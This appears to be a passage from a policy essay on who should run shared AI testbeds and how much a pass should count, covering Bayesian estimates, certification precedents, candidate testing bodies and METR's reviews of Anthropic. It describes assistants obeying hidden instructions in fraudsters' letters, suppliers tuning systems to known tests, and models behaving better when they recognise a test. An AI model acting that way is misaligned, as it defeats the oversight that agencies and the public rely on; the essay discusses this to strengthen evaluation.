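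The physical results would transfer less well. If the second town uses as much water as the first but has a tower half the size, the tower will be empty an hour and a half after the 25% alarm, instead of three hours. An operator who lives two hours away will arrive half an hour after the water has run out. The same failure by the same assistant would therefore cause low pressure in the first town but cut off the water in the second.

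Differences between controllers matter too. In PLCBench, agents read data from one controller in all 60 runs, but from two of the others in only 12 runs each. The process also made a large difference. On the two easiest controllers, the four weaker models succeeded in 15 of 24 attacks on a single tank, but in only 3 of 24 on a system of four connected tanks. Zhou and colleagues measured attacks, but their results suggest that any product tested on one controller may behave differently on another.

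A shared testbed could cover some of this variation by stocking the most common controllers and simulating several typical networks, including one with a small tower. Its reports could list the conditions under which each result holds. For the pump assistant, these might be a tower with at least ten hours' supply at its normal minimum level, a low-level alarm that does not depend on the main sensor, and an operator who can arrive within an hour. A small utility could check the list without AI expertise.

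It would still need a short test of its own, because an installer might have connected the wrong sensor or left out the 80% rule. Staff could choose a time of low demand, fill the tower, have an operator stand by the manual controls, and disconnect the AI service. In the first town, a full tower would take more than five hours to fall to 55%, so staff could wait for the level to reach 80%, see whether a pump started, and step in if none did.

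Some services have little margin for error. A hospital cannot safely use patients to test whether an AI system mismanages its oxygen supply, and a grid operator has seconds to correct a mistake. For these services, a shared test on similar equipment may be the only realistic trial before the system goes live, so the test equipment has to match their own installation much more closely than a test water tower would need to match a particular town's.

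## Who should run a shared testbed, and how far should its results count?

When a water company relies on somebody else's test, how much a pass should reassure it depends on how likely a serious flaw seemed beforehand and how many such flaws the test catches.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency think there is a 20% chance that the assistant has a serious flaw that would let a fraudster redirect payments. Out of 100 assistants like this one, 20 would have the flaw. A test that catches 80% of such flaws and raises no false alarms would fail 16 of those 20 and pass the other 84 assistants, including 4 with the flaw. An assistant that passes has a 4 in 84 chance of being flawed, or about 5%. If the test catches only 30% of such flaws, 94 assistants pass and 14 of them are flawed, so a pass lowers the chance only from 20% to about 15%.

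If the chance that a flaw is present was *p* before the test, and the test catches a share *d* of such flaws, the chance that the flaw is present after a pass is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). This follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability given new evidence.

| Chance of a flaw before the test | After passing a test that catches 30% | After passing a test that catches 80% |
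|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 17% |

Two reviewers whose initial estimates are 5% and 50% will still disagree after seeing the same passing result, and that result gives neither a reason to think the other foolish.

If nobody has measured what share of flaws the test catches, the chance of a flaw after a pass could be anywhere from almost zero to the original 20%. An agency that can tolerate a 10% chance needs a test that catches at least 56% of flaws. Testers can roughly measure the catch rate by looking for flaws planted in the system. If they catch seven of ten planted flaws and find no real one, the estimated risk falls from 20% to about 7%. But with only ten planted flaws, the plausible range is 3% to 13%, so the agency still could not be sure of meeting its limit.

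A fail is usually stronger evidence than a pass. If the test raises no false alarms, a fail proves that the flaw exists. If the test wrongly fails 10% of sound assistants and catches 80% of flawed ones, a fail raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to 67%. False alarms should be rare when a program scores a hijacking test. The tax authority should therefore take the benefits agency's fail very seriously, even if it gives a pass much less weight.

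The 5% is also only the chance that a flaw exists. It does not include how many fraudsters will look for the flaw, or how much they could steal. If somebody were certain to exploit it, the expected loss would be $10,000 for a system where they could steal $200,000, and $2.5 million for one where they could steal $50 million. An agency might accept the smaller risk and refuse the larger one after identical test results.

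The calculation also doesn't cover changes after the test. Suppose the supplier updates the model every two months, and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a new serious flaw. After a year, the chance that the assistant has a flaw would be about 30%, higher than before the test.

### Results that buyers already share

Buyers already rely on other people's tests in cryptography, face recognition, cloud computing and car safety.

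| Scheme | Who tests | Who pays | What the public sees | How long a result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140, for modules that encrypt data | Accredited private laboratories, whose reports NIST and Canada's cyber centre review | The vendor | A certificate and a description of the module | Normally five years |
| NIST's face recognition tests | NIST, using photographs that developers cannot see | The government | Error rates under the developer's name | No expiry date, but only for the version submitted |
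| FedRAMP, for cloud services | Accredited private assessors | Mostly the cloud company | A list of approved services; agencies can see the evidence | As long as regular reassessments go well |
| US government crash tests | Laboratories working for the road safety agency | The government | Star ratings and crash data | Until the carmaker makes a relevant change to the model |

Each scheme has also had a failure relevant to AI. In January 2010 SySS, a German security company, showed how to unlock USB sticks with FIPS 140 certificates. The encryption was sound, but the password program on the user's computer sent the same unlocking code to every stick, so an attacker could send the code without knowing the password. NIST initially thought the flaw lay in this program, outside the module it had certified. An agency could make the same mistake by putting a well-tested model into an assistant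 with carelessly set permissions.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software matched a grainy picture from a shop's camera to his driving licence photo. NIST had tested algorithms from the companies that supplied the software's technology. Those tests measured how often algorithms confuse faces but could not measure how detectives would treat a doubtful match.

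Shared evaluation results save little work if buyers can ignore them, and agencies did not always use FedRAMP. GAO found in 2019 that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed had used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, including one that had used 90 such services.

The crash test example comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a body funded by American insurers that runs its own tests. In 2012 it began testing how cars fare when the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Carmakers strengthened their cars, and many earned top ratings. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a top rating. Several manufacturers had improved the driver's side more than the passenger's side, which the institute had not been testing.

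Shared testing works best when the product stays the same, buyers use it in similar ways, and somebody requires them to use tested products. Encryption comes close to meeting all three conditions. An encryption module does the same job in a tax office as in a hospital, and federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules.

AI meets these conditions less well. A company can change a hosted model overnight, although an agency can ask for a fixed version in its contract or run an open-weight model on its own computers. But keeping to a fixed version can delay repairs, as users of FIPS 140 know well. Repairing a flaw changes the module, so an agency may have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired one still awaiting approval. Vendors have waited more than a year for NIST to review a laboratory's report, and an AI developer can release several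 models in that time.

Agencies use models in similar enough ways to share results on how often a model obeys hidden instructions, but not on what happens after it obeys. The third condition is the easiest to meet because OMB or GSA could require suppliers to submit their products to a shared test.

### Six candidates

The body that runs the testbed needs access to models, skilled staff and independence. It also has to work quickly and be accountable for its mistakes. None of the six main candidates does well on all of these.

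| Candidate | Access | Skill | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and CAISSI | Voluntary agreements | Broad, but a small team | No money from developers; close to the White House | Limited by staff numbers | Congress and GAO |
| NSA | Voluntary framework | Excellent at hacking | Judges models it also wants to use | Up to 30 days with a model | Mostly secret |
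| Federally funded research centres | Through the government | Strong in cybersecurity | No money from developers; defence money | Adds a step | Their government sponsors |
| Independent clearinghouse | Companies opt in | Depends on the auditors | Assigns auditors neutrally | Someone has to create it first | Government oversight |
| Body funded by AI companies | Models that companies volunteer | Could afford the best staff | Weak | Probably fast | Its members, unless a law adds more |
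| Auditors under the White House accord | By contract | Uneven | Paid by the companies they examine | No date for finishing | Company boards |

NIST is the natural choice to run a shared procedure because it already runs AITE, the face recognition tests and FIPS 140 validation. But ABC News reported that its testing centre, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including overheads, that budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

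Taylor regrets that the centre's predecessor had neither the funding nor the access to put evaluation teams inside the leading AI companies. He compares such teams to engineers in chip factories, who measure each wafer after every step and so learn which step went wrong. Evaluators who test only the finished model learn just that it failed, often too late to change how the company trained it.

CAISI also lacks a permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

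Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration was planning to move three of CAISSI's senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

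According to ABC News, critics of the centre's closer ties to the White House fear for the independence of its findings, while others think the ties could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since a centre can gain a bigger budget and lose the freedom to publish bad news. Cairncross was reportedly among the officials who had told it to pause its public reports in June, which supports the critics, but there is no public evidence that anybody has changed a finding.

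### Checking the NSA's work

The NSA has the best hackers of the six candidates and can use classified evidence, but it helps to set the threshold it applies. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to act as assessors between the developers and the agencies that decide. These centres are nonprofits that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates for this role include parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

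The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. They also have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do under FedRAMP. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts.

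Those contracts also create a conflict of interest. The Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and sponsors several of them. A centre that hopes to keep its defence work might hesitate to report that the NSA's benchmark is faulty. The problem would be smaller if an assessor with a different sponsor, such as a Department of Energy laboratory, occasionally repeated the test.

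### When the companies pay

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the leading AI companies. It would test models that the companies submit voluntarily up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms fund. But the law requires most of those firms to join, and a government regulator supervises FINRA. A body that companies could leave after a bad result would have much less power over them.

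The White House has opted for private auditors. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are any standards to audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no deadline for the auditors to finish.

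According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That wording covers incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. It does not obviously cover a model that follows instructions in a fraudster's letter and changes a record it has permission to change, so the benefits agency could learn little from even a thorough audit.

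Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what makes an auditor independent or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped to design the controls it examines, or might agree to leave a major risk out of the audit. The gaps Desai describes are real, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies' compliance.

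A company that chooses its own auditor can choose a weak one. Suppose five auditors catch 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 30% of serious flaws. If the company picks the weakest, a pass only lowers a 20% risk of a serious flaw to about 15%. If somebody else assigns an auditor at random, a pass lowers it to about 10% on average. Some companies would choose the best auditor, but outsiders could not easily tell which ones had.

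The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits so that companies don't choose their own, and collect fees from companies that opt in. Part of its case for outside auditors is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of the president. But the president could also put pressure on the clearinghouse through the officials who oversee it. And because participation is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result has good reason to stay out. Government buyers could fix this by accepting only models whose developers take part.

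### An assessor that agreed but was not convinced

METR's work for Anthropic shows why an assessor's conclusion is not enough on its own. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that the claim was right. But METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

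In terms of the earlier calculation, METR began with a fairly low estimate of the risk and did not think the company's tests would catch much. Its agreement should therefore weaken as models become more capable, even if the next round of tests also finds nothing. A testbed that published only "risk low: assessor agrees" would leave out the strength of the evidence, which is what a buyer most needs to know. Its reports should state that separately from the conclusion.

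METR had judged an earlier Anthropic report more harshly. Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By November METR agreed that the risk from the July models had been low, though its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

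The terms of access affected what METR could publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and asked for only minor changes. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The redactions made this better-informed assessment harder for outsiders to check than the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, although METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions.

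Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot act like a bank regulator. METR has about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI models but not cash from developers, and acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access. METR has criticised Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that these ties keep it quiet. But the concerns about staff numbers and access remain, and they would apply to almost any small assessor that depends on a company's goodwill.

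### Dividing the work

For products that agencies buy, the most promising arrangement would copy FIPS 140 but not let vendors choose the laboratory. NIST would write the procedure, keep the secret attack set and accredit private laboratories. Vendors would pay into a common fund, and NIST would assign each product to a laboratory and publish the result. NIST would also occasionally plant flaws to measure how many each laboratory catches, and drop laboratories that catch too few.

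The supplier of the benefits assistant would pay the fee, and the laboratory would test the product with hidden instructions. The agency would then test its own permissions and scanner, and one of its officials would still sign to accept the risk. This arrangement would need more staff than CAISI has, but far fewer than NIST would need to do all the testing itself.

Testing for dangerous abilities needs a different arrangement, because few private laboratories should handle unreleased models or classified tests. The NSA could keep its hacking benchmark while an outside research centre repeated a sample of the NSA's tests. CAISSI and the national laboratories could do the biological and chemical work. GAO could audit both arrangements and report to Congress, even if part of its report had to be secret.

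### How a pass can make things worse

Suppliers learn what a test contains and tune their systems to it, like the supplier whose system blocked the trap letters it had been given but few of the others. If tuning reduces the share of flaws that a test catches from 80% to 30%, the risk that a system that passed still has a flaw triples from about 5% to 15%, although the certificate looks the same. Measuring that share once with planted flaws, when the test is new, is therefore not enough.

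Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, and could not find one. Such a result cannot show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, so the assessors needed harder tasks or other evidence. A security test report should state when the test found no upper limit.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. If a test would catch 80% of hidden flaws, but flawed models recognise it half the time and behave well when they do, it catches only 40%. A pass then lowers a 20% risk of a hidden flaw to 13% instead of 5%.

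Volkswagen's emissions scandal is a famous case of this problem. The company deliberately installed software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of its cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by measuring cars on ordinary roads. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, but the remedy is similar. The benefits agency could add a few trap letters about invented claimants to its real post, with payments to those claimants blocked, and check whether the assistant behaves as it did in the laboratory.

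The last danger is that an official treats a pass as permission to remove other safeguards. Suppose the assistant has a 20% chance of a serious flaw before the test, and a clerk who checks every change of address would stop 90% of hijacked changes. After a pass, the chance of a flaw falls to about 5%, and the official removes the clerk's check. Every hijacked change now gets through, so the expected harm is about 2.4 times what it was before the test.

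A shared result should therefore list the permissions and human checks in place during the test, and lapse if an agency removes one of them. An agency could use the result to avoid repeating the test, but would need new evidence before giving the assistant more freedom.
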